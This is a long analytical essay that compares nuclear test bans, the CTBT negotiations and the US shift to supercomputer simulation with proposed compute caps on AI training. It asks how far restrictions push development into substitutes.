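# Nuclear test bans, simulation and limits on AI training: does restricting one visible activity push development into substitutes?

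## What did the nuclear test bans forbid, and how is AI training compared with them?

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states not to detonate nuclear devices, or not to detonate them in certain places or above a certain size. Between 1945 and the late 1990s, the nuclear-armed states carried out more than 2,000 explosive tests, meaning detonations that produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Nearly all of these states then stopped testing, but their weapons laboratories continued, moving much of their work to supercomputers and laboratory experiments. Some proposals for limiting artificial intelligence (AI) are similar in that they would forbid the largest computations used to build new AI systems but leave much other work alone. It is not known whether developers would then reach the same results by other routes, and the nuclear case is one of the few precedents with a long record.

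### What the tests were for, and how states restricted them

Laboratories exploded new weapon designs to find out directly whether they worked. Tests also helped to check that weapons already in stock still worked and that an accident would not set them off. Other tests measured weapon effects, such as what blast and radiation do to military equipment. President Carter came close to agreeing to a complete ban in the late 1970s but pulled back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016), he gave way to the argument that the United States needed tests both to keep existing weapons reliable and to develop new ones. A substitute for testing can serve one of these two purposes well and the other badly.

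The Congressional Research Service counts 1,030 nuclear tests by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union, 210 by France, and 45 each by Britain and China. Four measures restricted testing.

| Year | Measure | What it forbade | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | In force since 1963; underground tests stayed legal |
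| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, between the United States and the Soviet Union | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb | Ratified only in 1990 |
| 1992 | US moratorium, by act of Congress | All US explosive tests until July 1993; President Clinton then extended it | The United States has not tested since |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | All nuclear explosions, military or civilian | Signed by most states; not in force |

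The first treaty was a response to radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests, which had set off protests around the world. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, both superpowers also wanted better relations. They failed to agree on underground tests, largely because of a dispute over inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year, but Khrushchev offered three. As Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, the treaty left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checks.

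The 1992 US moratorium followed a Soviet halt in 1990 and a French one in April 1992. When Clinton extended it in July 1993, he conceded that further tests would have some benefits for safety and reliability, but judged that they would damage efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He also promised to "explore other means of maintaining our confidence" in the arsenal, and this official search for substitutes became the stockpile stewardship programme.

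The CTBT went further than the earlier treaties, and the United States reads it as a zero-yield standard, under which no experiment may produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network (*Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea is the only state known to have tested in this century, most recently in 2017. This restraint may not last, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which they deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon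 states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

Explosions are convenient to ban because other states can detect them from a distance. The CTBT's network of about 300 stations monitors seismic, underwater and low-frequency sound waves and samples the air for radioactive particles. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no clear, prominent case of a state violating a test ban.

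### Displacement

The 1963 treaty led to a clear example of displacement, the shift of effort from a restricted activity to another activity, place or actor. Its signatories moved their tests underground and, as Hall notes in *30 years later* (2026), kept using them to develop new weapons.

Stated exactly, the displacement claim is that a restriction on one activity moves effort into substitutes, and that these substitutes cancel some share of what the restriction would have achieved had nothing else changed. A substitute is any permitted or unobserved activity that serves some of the purpose of the restricted one. The share it cancels is the displacement rate, which runs from 0 to 1:

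net reduction = direct reduction × (1 − displacement rate)

In an invented example, a weapons programme would complete ten new designs in a decade. A ban on explosions would stop eight of them if the laboratories had no substitutes, so the direct reduction is eight designs. If computer models and laboratory experiments let six of those eight go ahead anyway, the displacement rate is 6/8, or 0.75, and the net reduction is 8 × (1 − 0.75) = 2 designs. The rate ranges from 0, when there is no displacement and all eight stay stopped, to 1, when displacement is full and the ban stops nothing. Anything in between is partial displacement. People who complain that a ban "just pushes the work elsewhere" are usually claiming full displacement, but their evidence often shows only that some work moved, meaning that the rate is above 0.

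The formula is hard to apply because nobody can observe the direct reduction, which is what would have happened without substitutes. The rate also depends on what one counts. Displacement undid little of the 1963 treaty's effect on fallout, because underground explosions put far less radioactivity into the air. But if the aim was to slow the development of weapons, the rate was probably close to 1.

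Four measures help to describe a substitute: resources (the money, time and skill a given result takes), completeness (the share of the banned activity's purpose it serves), visibility (how easily outsiders can detect it) and access (who can use it). Underground testing took more resources than testing in the open air because each shot needed a deep shaft or tunnel. It was nearly complete for proving a design. It was less visible, as the quarrel over inspections showed, and the states that mattered most could use it.

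A substitute's completeness roughly sets the maximum displacement rate. If researchers can use a method to answer only half of the questions they could answer with a test, it is unlikely to cancel much more than half of a ban's effect. Cost and access determine how close anyone gets to that maximum, and how soon. Visibility matters mainly for what governments can do next, since they will struggle to restrict a substitute they cannot see.

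### Training runs, compute and inference

A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them by repeatedly adjusting them using data. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), defines training broadly to include both the first long run, or pre-training, and any later run that modifies the finished model, or post-training.

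The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. This total is commonly called "compute". Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. The same chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once. A compute threshold is the size above which a law imposes a duty on runs, such as reporting, and a compute cap is the size above which it forbids them. The draft treaty has both, with the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP.

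Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability, as methods or data improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP now would need about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, and developers could train more capable models every year without exceeding a cap fixed in FLOP.

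Inference means running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program, without changing its parameters. Developers can still get better results by using more compute at this stage, typically by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that specialists disagree about whether thresholds should count this compute.

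Applied to AI, the displacement claim is that if a cap forbids large training runs, developers will put their effort into algorithms, data, small runs and inference, and capabilities will keep rising. Researchers who take caps seriously accept at least part of this. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap of the kind Scher and colleagues propose and says that it "will not pause AI development", because data and algorithms will keep improving. Scher and colleagues agree that a limit on compute alone would let capabilities grow through algorithms, so their draft also restricts some research. The disagreement is over the size of the displacement rate and whether a treaty could lower it.

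### Who compares AI limits with test bans, and why

AI is now compared with nuclear weapons so often that Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the analogy has prevailed over some fifty others. Few of these comparisons concern test bans. Proposals for AI treaties more often borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which allows most states nuclear energy but not nuclear weapons. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drew on that treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens a training run to enriching uranium in centrifuges, a large industrial process that inspectors can watch.

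Whether one compares AI training to uranium enrichment or to explosive testing affects how well one expects substitutes to work. Enrichment produces material for a bomb, and a state that cannot enrich uranium or obtain plutonium cannot build one. An explosive test produces knowledge, and a state that cannot test still has its weapons and can seek that knowledge in other ways. A training run produces a model and also teaches the developer which methods work. Because a cap on training limits the models developers can produce, it resembles a limit on enrichment and may be hard to get round. It also resembles a test ban, because developers may find other ways to learn which methods work.

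The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses test bans for a narrow purpose. Its notes on the training limits cite the 150-kiloton cap of 1974 as a precedent for writing a number into a treaty, which avoids later disputes over vague wording. Scher and colleagues also see a parallel in what the limits restrict, since the 1974 cap was meant to hinder somewhat the development of larger warheads, and larger training runs have so far produced more capable and therefore more dangerous models. The 1963 treaty appears only in a footnote. They caution that precedent shows that a plan can be carried out, "not that it will be effective". In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher likewise presents the historical cases as evidence that similar things exist, not that the treaty would be routine.

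That caution is justified, because the 1974 treaty is a weak precedent for an effective cap. It allowed every test below 150 kilotons, and a few years after it was signed, the need to develop new weapons was still one of the reasons Carter did not agree to a full ban. The cap evidently left plenty of room for weapons development.

Others draw lessons about verification from the test bans. Baker studied them alongside other nuclear treaties to judge whether states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI training. He concludes that they could, provided that governments first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up an initial, limited inspection system. He adds that a compute threshold would ideally change as algorithms become more efficient. This is an example of the displacement problem, since developers could use better algorithms in place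 of more compute. Daley draws a less encouraging lesson from the 1963 ban, that each step to increase assurance may also reveal something of strategic value. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon warn AI specialists against confusing inspections inside a state for diverted nuclear material with states' monitoring of one another's conduct, which for the CTBT happens entirely at a distance.

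*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the fullest survey of this literature, sorts 43 works by the problem they address: the early control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation. Hatz's typical models for agreements on military AI are treaties on missiles, strategic arsenals, and chemical and biological weapons. She does not include test bans among them, although the survey covers Baker's study.

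Hatz also lists general objections to the comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. Software is intangible and hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear development. Experts and states disagree about how dangerous AI is, and AI changes quickly and unpredictably. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make several of the same points in *AI and the A-bomb*. They report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. They also argue that little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly. They do grant one similarity, that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, which for AI are advanced chips.

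Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, and show what will not work, which the differences can also help to show. This seems right for displacement, though some of the objections matter much more than others. The lack of agreement about risk affects whether states would sign a cap, but has little effect on what happens after they sign. The general-purpose character of AI and the role of private firms affect displacement directly. Weapons laboratories had one customer, who had to pay for every substitute, whereas AI developers have a commercial market that rewards cheaper training and better inference with or without a cap. Their substitutes therefore start from a stronger position on cost and access.

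A harder objection to answer, which Hatz takes from two of the works under review, is that we cannot observe what would have happened without the bans. Nobody can rerun the 1990s with testing allowed and count the weapons that would have followed, so any displacement rate for the test bans is a judgement based on what the laboratories could and could not do without explosions.

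## What counts as a nuclear test, and what did the ban leave legal?

Many kinds of weapons experiment fall between a computer calculation and a full nuclear explosion, and a test ban has to specify which ones are allowed. The permitted experiments can then serve as substitutes for the banned ones. The United States first had to make this distinction in 1958, when it, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped explosive testing for almost three years.

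### Hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos

When this moratorium began, Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, had an unsolved safety problem. A fall or a bullet could set off the chemical explosives in a nuclear weapon, and designers wanted such an accident to release almost no nuclear energy. By the US criterion, a weapon is "one-point safe" if detonating its explosives at a single point has less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a nuclear yield above four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT equivalent. Designers found this hard to calculate, so they usually checked it with a test. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, mention a safety test in Nevada in December 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced an evacuation.

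With testing suspended, Los Alamos turned to hydronuclear experiments, in which scientists used chemical explosives on a weapon assembly but kept the chain reaction just below, or barely past, the point at which it sustains itself. According to the laboratory's own account, *Hydronuclear experiments*, the work helped to identify one-point safety problems in some of the weapons of the time. Some of the changes needed to fix them required explosive tests, so Los Alamos could not make those changes until testing resumed at the end of 1961.

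The United States did not count these experiments as tests, most likely because they released so little energy. In its account, the laboratory calls the release "slight, but insignificant". Cochran and Paine (1995) explain the physical basis for the distinction in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*. The core may melt, but it does not get hot enough to explode like a bomb. They add that there is no internationally accepted definition of a hydronuclear test. Under the later zero-yield standard, the Los Alamos experiments that went past the self-sustaining point would be illegal, however little energy they released.

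Cochran and Paine, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found signs in the Los Alamos record that the experiments were not only for safety and that at least one helped develop a low-yield battlefield warhead. Livermore, the other US design laboratory, also ran experiments during the moratorium, but their number, yields and purposes were still secret in 1995. Russian sources described many Soviet experiments with yields below 100 kilograms, at unknown dates. Both superpowers therefore entered the 1990s negotiations knowing that very small releases of nuclear energy could be useful.

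### Four pounds, ten tons or 500 tons

Negotiations on the CTBT opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the talks, describes parallel private meetings among the five recognised nuclear powers about "activities not prohibited". All five called the treaty comprehensive, but each wanted to exempt some kind of explosion or experiment. Johnson reports the following yields.

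| State | Yield it wanted to keep legal (TNT equivalent) | Multiple of the US figure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | 1 |
| Britain | About 45 kilograms | 25 |
| Russia | 10 tons | About 5,600 |
| France | 100–300 tons | About 56,000–170,000 |
| China | No formal figure; perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a threshold | About 280,000 |

The US took its figure directly from the one-point safety criterion, and American officials regarded it as a margin for error, not a threshold. Cochran and Paine put the French position slightly lower, at 100–200 tons.

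Some of these differences reflect how well each state could do without explosions. States with weaker substitutes wanted larger explosions to stay legal. The United States had by far the most test data, while France had not yet refined its simulation methods. According to Cochran and Paine, China wanted substantial yields because it thought it was worse than its rivals at using low-yield and non-nuclear data in supercomputer models.

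Britain and France also asked for a right to test the safety of their weapons "in exceptional circumstances", which France suggested might mean every five or ten years. China, Russia, the United States and the states without nuclear weapons opposed this because nobody could verify that a "safety" test was not also being used to improve a design. Britain and France gave up the proposal in April 1995.

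In Washington, some officials wanted a higher limit than four pounds. The Clinton administration had considered a threshold of one kiloton (1,000 tons) in 1993 and decided against it. In 1995 the Pentagon and some officials at the White House and State Department pressed for 500 tons as a compromise, and Defense Secretary William Perry acknowledged in June that the options ranged from zero to several hundred tons. Robert Bell, the arms control director at the National Security Council, thought 500 tons could settle the dispute among the five powers. The Department of Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed it. American campaign groups argued that a 500-ton threshold would still allow field tests of new low-yield or miniaturised warheads, and so would leave part of weapons development unrestricted.

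The case for a threshold rested on keeping existing weapons safe and reliable, and two studies weakened that case. In April 1995 Cochran and Paine argued that hydronuclear tests add little for this purpose, because technicians would also find any decay serious enough to show up in one by taking the weapon apart and X-raying it. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary then commissioned a study from JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the US government. On 4 August 1995 JASON reported, in Johnson's summary, that explosions below a kiloton would be of only marginal use in ensuring the safety of the stockpile.

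Low-yield tests may still be useful to a weapons programme. Cochran and Paine thought that a state could combine them with computer models to prepare a range of "candidate" warheads, ready for full-scale testing as soon as it left the treaty. If they were right, allowing small explosions would have let weapons development continue during the ban, and some of the ban's effect would have been only a delay.

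### India's and Indonesia's definitions

The five nuclear powers were settling the scope of the treaty in private, and other delegations resented it. Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the working group on legal questions, therefore called a meeting on the treaty's scope on 27 June 1995. India and Indonesia both brought stricter definitions.

India wanted to forbid explosions and "any release of nuclear energy caused by the assembly or compression" of nuclear material, by chemical explosives or by other means. This would have ended hydronuclear experiments at every yield. Read strictly, it might also have ended subcritical experiments, since compressing plutonium causes some extra fission even without a self-sustaining chain reaction. India had adapted the text from Cochran and Paine, whose version covered only compression by chemical explosives or propellants. The words "other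 means" extended the ban to inertial confinement fusion, a laboratory technique that compresses tiny amounts of fuel, typically with lasers. Johnson points out that India itself was interested in developing this technique. She also notes that the draft would have permitted peaceful nuclear explosions, which India said it opposed, and would have obliged states to prevent explosions in places they did not control. Australian, British and German diplomats publicly derided the text, and no Western delegation took up India's offer to revise it.

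Indonesia proposed a broader ban. From 1994 it argued that the treaty should cover "testing through super-computer simulation", because only full coverage would stop the existing nuclear powers from improving their arsenals. The text it formally proposed in 1995 would have prohibited any activity to test nuclear weapons, explosive or not. This was the only proposal that directly addressed displacement, by banning the substitutes along with explosive tests.

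An inspector enforcing India's draft would have had to establish that energy had been released, which instruments can in principle measure, while one enforcing Indonesia's would have had to establish the purpose of an activity. A supercomputer can model a warhead one day and the weather the next, and an inspector could tell which only by seeing the program or questioning the people who wrote it. Indonesia's ban would have left the fewest legal substitutes, but any remaining shift to substitutes would have been almost impossible to see from outside.

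### Why zero yield won and simulation stayed legal

Zero yield was an unlikely outcome when the talks began. Johnson thinks that in mid-1994 many delegations would have accepted hydronuclear experiments in exchange for an early test ban. They wanted the ban before April 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were to decide whether to extend that treaty indefinitely. France, Britain and China slowed the negotiations, and the date passed without a ban. On 11 May 1995 the nuclear powers obtained the indefinite extension. China exploded a weapon four days later, and in June President Chirac announced that France would carry out up to eight tests in the South Pacific. The states without nuclear weapons felt betrayed, and by the time they learned of the 500-ton proposal they would no longer accept any threshold.

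In 1994, supporters of hydronuclear experiments argued that the treaty might as well allow them, since nobody could reliably verify a ban on such small releases of energy. From early 1995, opponents replied that legal small explosions would make illegal ones harder to identify, because states would conduct both underground at the same sites after similar preparations. A ban on all nuclear explosions would at least spare inspectors from deciding whether a given explosion was above or below a permitted limit.

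Public pressure then pushed the nuclear powers to accept a zero-yield ban. Consumers in several countries boycotted French goods, especially wine. In the United States, 137 members of Congress signed letters supporting such a ban, and campaigners collected more than 35,000 letters and messages in under two months. France accepted zero yield on 10 August 1995, and Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day. Britain followed in September. China dropped its competing wording in March 1996, and Russia formally agreed in May.

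The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", a phrase Australia proposed in March 1995, but it does not define "explosion" or contain the word "zero". The United States, Russia, Britain and France originally liked this vagueness, while China pressed for clear definitions. Cochran and Paine describe a plan to have the chairman read a list of exceptions into the record, so that wording of this kind would allow low-yield tests. Clinton's announcement gave the wording the opposite meaning, that such tests were banned. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) maintains that all five powers now accept this zero-yield reading. Rodgers and Bermudez, however, call zero yield more a political distinction than a technical one, because it is hard to define where a chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. The five powers do share an understanding,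 but it rests on government statements that a later government could reinterpret.

Simulation stayed legal partly because of this wording, since a calculation is not an explosion. The wording itself reflected what the nuclear powers were willing to sign. France had said from the start that a treaty must leave room for "the acquisition of simulation capabilities". A British defence minister said in 1994 that his government aimed to use and develop "alternative technologies". Clinton made a well-funded stockpile stewardship programme a condition of joining, and Russia attached a similar list of conditions. Indonesia's proposal was barely considered, because the conference held few open discussions on scope while the five powers bargained among themselves.

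Even with more support, a ban on computer simulations would have been hard to verify. Germany and Sweden had proposed to forbid preparations for a test as well as the test itself. Several governments, including all the nuclear powers except China, lobbied against this, arguing that preparations were hard to define and expensive to monitor. Those objections apply more strongly to a computer program inside a secret laboratory.

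Miguel Marín Bosch, the Mexican ambassador who chaired the negotiations in 1994, took a harsher view. He said early in 1995 that technologically advanced nations "reach a point where they can discard a certain weapon" or activity, and then move to ban it for everyone else. This fits the United States well, since it could accept a zero-yield ban because it expected its substitutes to be good, and it insisted on keeping them. His description fits France and China less well, because both carried out more explosions before they signed.

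### Subcritical experiments

Late in 1995, during the talks, the US Department of Energy announced that it would begin subcritical experiments in Nevada. In these experiments, scientists use chemical explosives to put plutonium or other nuclear material under extreme pressure, but the amount or arrangement of the material prevents a self-sustaining chain reaction. They measure how the material behaves and use the results to check their computer models. The United States held the first in 1997 and the thirty-fourth in May 2024.

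Subcritical experiments are legal under the zero-yield standard, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that an experiment was subcritical. Hydronuclear experiments are illegal because they briefly produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, and satellites cannot detect whether one occurred. Both kinds of experiment have taken place underground at the former test site. Johnson warned, as did Cochran and Paine, that preparations for hydronuclear experiments could look like preparations for a banned test, and the same is true of subcritical experiments.

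Negotiators had a chance to remove this ambiguity in 1994, when Iran proposed that states close their test sites and destroy the equipment. Algeria, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Ukraine endorsed the idea. The United States refused on behalf of the five powers, saying that the sites were also research laboratories. None of the supporters drafted treaty language for the proposal. Since 2005, the Arms Control Association and other groups have suggested that the nuclear powers adopt voluntary measures to show each other that activity at the sites is legal. Some governments initially dismissed that as premature.

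### The dispute over 22 June 2020

The United States and China are now in dispute over the sites. The dispute began on 30 October 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other states. He gave the order to the Department of War, but Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this work belongs to the Department of Energy, which already tests weapons regularly by various methods. Some people thought Trump meant explosions, while others thought he meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

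On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had hidden the 2020 explosion by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct US accusation that China had broken its obligations under the CTBT. Earlier US reports had only expressed concern about activity at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

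The physical evidence is limited. Another US official put the event at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude at about 2.75. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February he added that the stations had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart. He said the network can detect explosions of roughly 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that level, so the data were not enough to identify their cause.

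NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, independently found a small signal from the region. Its wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but a natural earthquake can look the same, especially in data from a single good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They caution that China could have used another part of the site or left no trace visible in satellite images, and that US intelligence agencies have evidence that outsiders do not.

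The 500-ton figure, about a thirtieth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, describes the network's general capability, and the detection limit varies by location. Liang cites a 2020 study by two experts at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, who thought that records of past tests could bring the limit at a known test site down to a few tons or less. Decoupling raises the limit by muffling the explosion, but the US National Academies of Sciences concluded in a 2012 report that a state attempting it would struggle to predict how much muffling it would get.

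According to the same report, a state cheating below the detection limit could use explosions under 100 tons for safety tests and to develop some low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tons and a kiloton to help improve or check more advanced designs. If the alleged Chinese test was a hydronuclear experiment just past the point where the chain reaction sustains itself, it would have been useful mainly for safety, for checking computer codes and for confirming some simple designs. Undetected tests can therefore partly replace full tests, but they become less useful as the yield falls.

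The treaty lets states demand short-notice on-site inspections in doubtful cases, but only after it enters into force. Until then, as the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) explains, signatories still have a legal duty not to defeat its purpose. China and the United States have both signed the treaty but not ratified it.

The United States has continued to press its case. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from late September 2026 of quiet talks between the two governments about China's growing arsenal and US doubts over its compliance. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled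 explosions. When it announced the experiment, NNSA (2026) again stated as fact that China had carried out a decoupled nuclear test in 2020. Nobody had independently confirmed this by 9 October, when the Arms Control Association reviewed the evidence.

Rodgers and Bermudez want the five nuclear powers to agree on a definition of a test, and they suggest that the United States, Russia and China visit one another's test sites. If the Trump administration insists on testing, they would rather have an agreement that allows monitored explosions, perhaps up to 500 tons, than unrestrained secret ones. A 500-ton limit would bring back the threshold that Clinton rejected in 1995.

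The proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites have better prospects. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites a source quoted by CNN, who said that China first raised the idea in meetings with US officials in 2026 and that the two sides discussed visits to their weapons laboratories. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a Russian state media report that also relied on Western press accounts, added that Washington was willing to discuss visits to the test sites. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September but did not discuss the plan.

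## How did weapons laboratories replace explosions with computers and laboratory experiments?

Weapons laboratories have used computers since the 1940s, when ENIAC, one of the first electronic machines, ran calculations for the hydrogen bomb. The laboratories first tried to replace explosions with computers during the testing moratorium of 1958–61. Livermore began a major expansion of its computer facility in 1960 to "simulate" nuclear tests, according to *Nuclear Testing and Fallout Programs at the University of California Lawrence Radiation Laboratory*. Explosions resumed in 1961, and for the next thirty years scientists used computers mainly to plan tests and interpret the results.

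When the US still tested nuclear weapons, the programs that calculate how a weapon behaves, called weapons codes, could stay fairly simple because a test would show whether they were right. In *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, an insiders' history of computing at Livermore, McCoy, Clouse and Neely describe how designers adjusted a code until its results matched a test, and could then trust it for similar devices under similar conditions. After the last US test, in September 1992, designers could no longer check an adjusted code against a new explosion.

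The laboratories were also losing money and staff as the Cold War ended. Livermore's computing centre shrank from 225 people in 1989 to 132 in 1992. David Nowak, who later ran the new computing programme there, showed senior managers a slide ranking the laboratory's computing capability slightly below Finland's.

### The bargain of 1995

Victor Reis took charge of the weapons programme at the Department of Energy in August 1993, with orders to shrink it. *Delivering Insight*, the official history of the computing programme (Larzelere, 2009), quotes him as saying, "The first thing I had to do was to save the Laboratories". Reis said the test ban provided the reason. His plan became the stockpile stewardship programme. It combined new experimental facilities, closer inspection of stored weapons, and the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which was to build the computers and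 codes.

President Clinton tied this programme to the treaty on 11 August 1995, the day he committed the United States to zero yield. Clinton (1995), in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, made six "safeguards" the conditions for joining. The White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997) sets them out in full. The United States would:

- run a stockpile stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments
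- maintain modern nuclear laboratories that could attract and keep scientists
- keep the basic ability to resume explosive testing
- improve its monitoring of the treaty
- improve its intelligence on foreign nuclear weapons
- be prepared to leave the treaty and test, if officials could no longer certify a weapon type critical to deterrence

The idea dated from 1963, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, supported the Limited Test Ban Treaty only on four similar conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first was a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests. In 1999 their chairman, General Henry Shelton, told senators that the chiefs supported the CTBT "with the safeguards package". Both times, the military accepted a ban in return for a promise to fund the substitute, which was underground explosions in 1963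 and simulation and experiments in the 1990s.

The United States might never have accepted a ban without substitutes, so some displacement may have been necessary to get a treaty at all. This makes the displacement rate harder to interpret.

The safeguards were only statements of presidential policy. In 1999 Senate Democrats tried to bind later presidents to them by writing them into the resolution of ratification. The attempt failed along with the treaty, but Congress still funded the stewardship programme.

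### Why 100 trillion operations a second

ASCI's planners wanted a computer that could perform 100 trillion operations a second (100 teraflops) within ten years. Randy Christensen of Livermore did most of the analysis behind this figure, which was based on the need to simulate weapons in three dimensions. Earlier codes had mostly used one or two dimensions, which is adequate for an object that is the same all the way round, but a defect that develops with age is in one particular place and breaks that symmetry.

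A simulation divides an object into small cells and calculates what happens in each one over a series of short time steps. A two-dimensional grid with 1,000 cells along each side has a million cells. Adding a third dimension of the same length brings the total to a billion, so the computer needs 1,000 times as much memory. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, gave Congress the same factor of 1,000 in March 1996 and said the three-dimensional calculations would take 100 years on the machines of the day. Halving the width of the cells to capture finer detail multiplies their number by eight, and many methods then also need time steps half as long, which makes sixteen times the work.

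Livermore's most powerful computer ran at 13.7 billion operations a second when the planners made their estimate, so a 100-teraflops machine would be about 7,300 times faster and would cut Hecker's 100 years to five days. This fits Christensen's aim in Science & Technology Review's *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998) of running in a few days a simulation that nobody would previously have attempted. The magazine, published by Livermore, called 100 teraflops the "entry-level" capability, just enough to run three-dimensional simulations as complex as the physics that scientists then understood.

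Faster computers could not make up for gaps in scientists' understanding of the physics. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, told Congress in 1996 that some aspects of nuclear explosions were "still not understood at the level of physical principles". House critics of Clinton's policy cited his remark to question whether a computer could simulate those aspects at all. Bruce Tarter, then director of Livermore, later recalled that he too had been very sceptical of ASCI.

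The deadline was ten years because both the weapons and the staff were aging. The planners wanted people who had worked on real tests to check the new codes against the old test data, and they expected most of those people to leave within a decade. Reis told a workshop in 1994 that if the simulations were not good enough by then, "we will need to go back to testing", which would probably not be an option. According to Hecker, the work would normally have taken three decades.

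### From Red to El Capitan

No company sold a large enough computer, so the laboratories paid manufacturers to link thousands of cheap desktop-type processors and rewrote their codes so that the processors could work together on one problem. Intel built the first machine, Red, with Sandia, and it became the first computer to pass one teraflop, according to *Sandia's heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing* in Sandia Lab News. The table gives theoretical peak speeds, which real calculations do not reach.

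| Machine | Laboratory | Year | Peak speed (teraflops) | Multiple of Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | 1996 | 1.8 | 1 |
| ASCI White | Livermore | 2000 | 12.3 | 7 |
| ASC Purple | Livermore | 2005 | 100 | 56 |
| Sequoia | Livermore | 2012 | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| Sierra | Livermore | 2018 | 125,000 | 69,000 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | 2,800,000 | 1.6 million |

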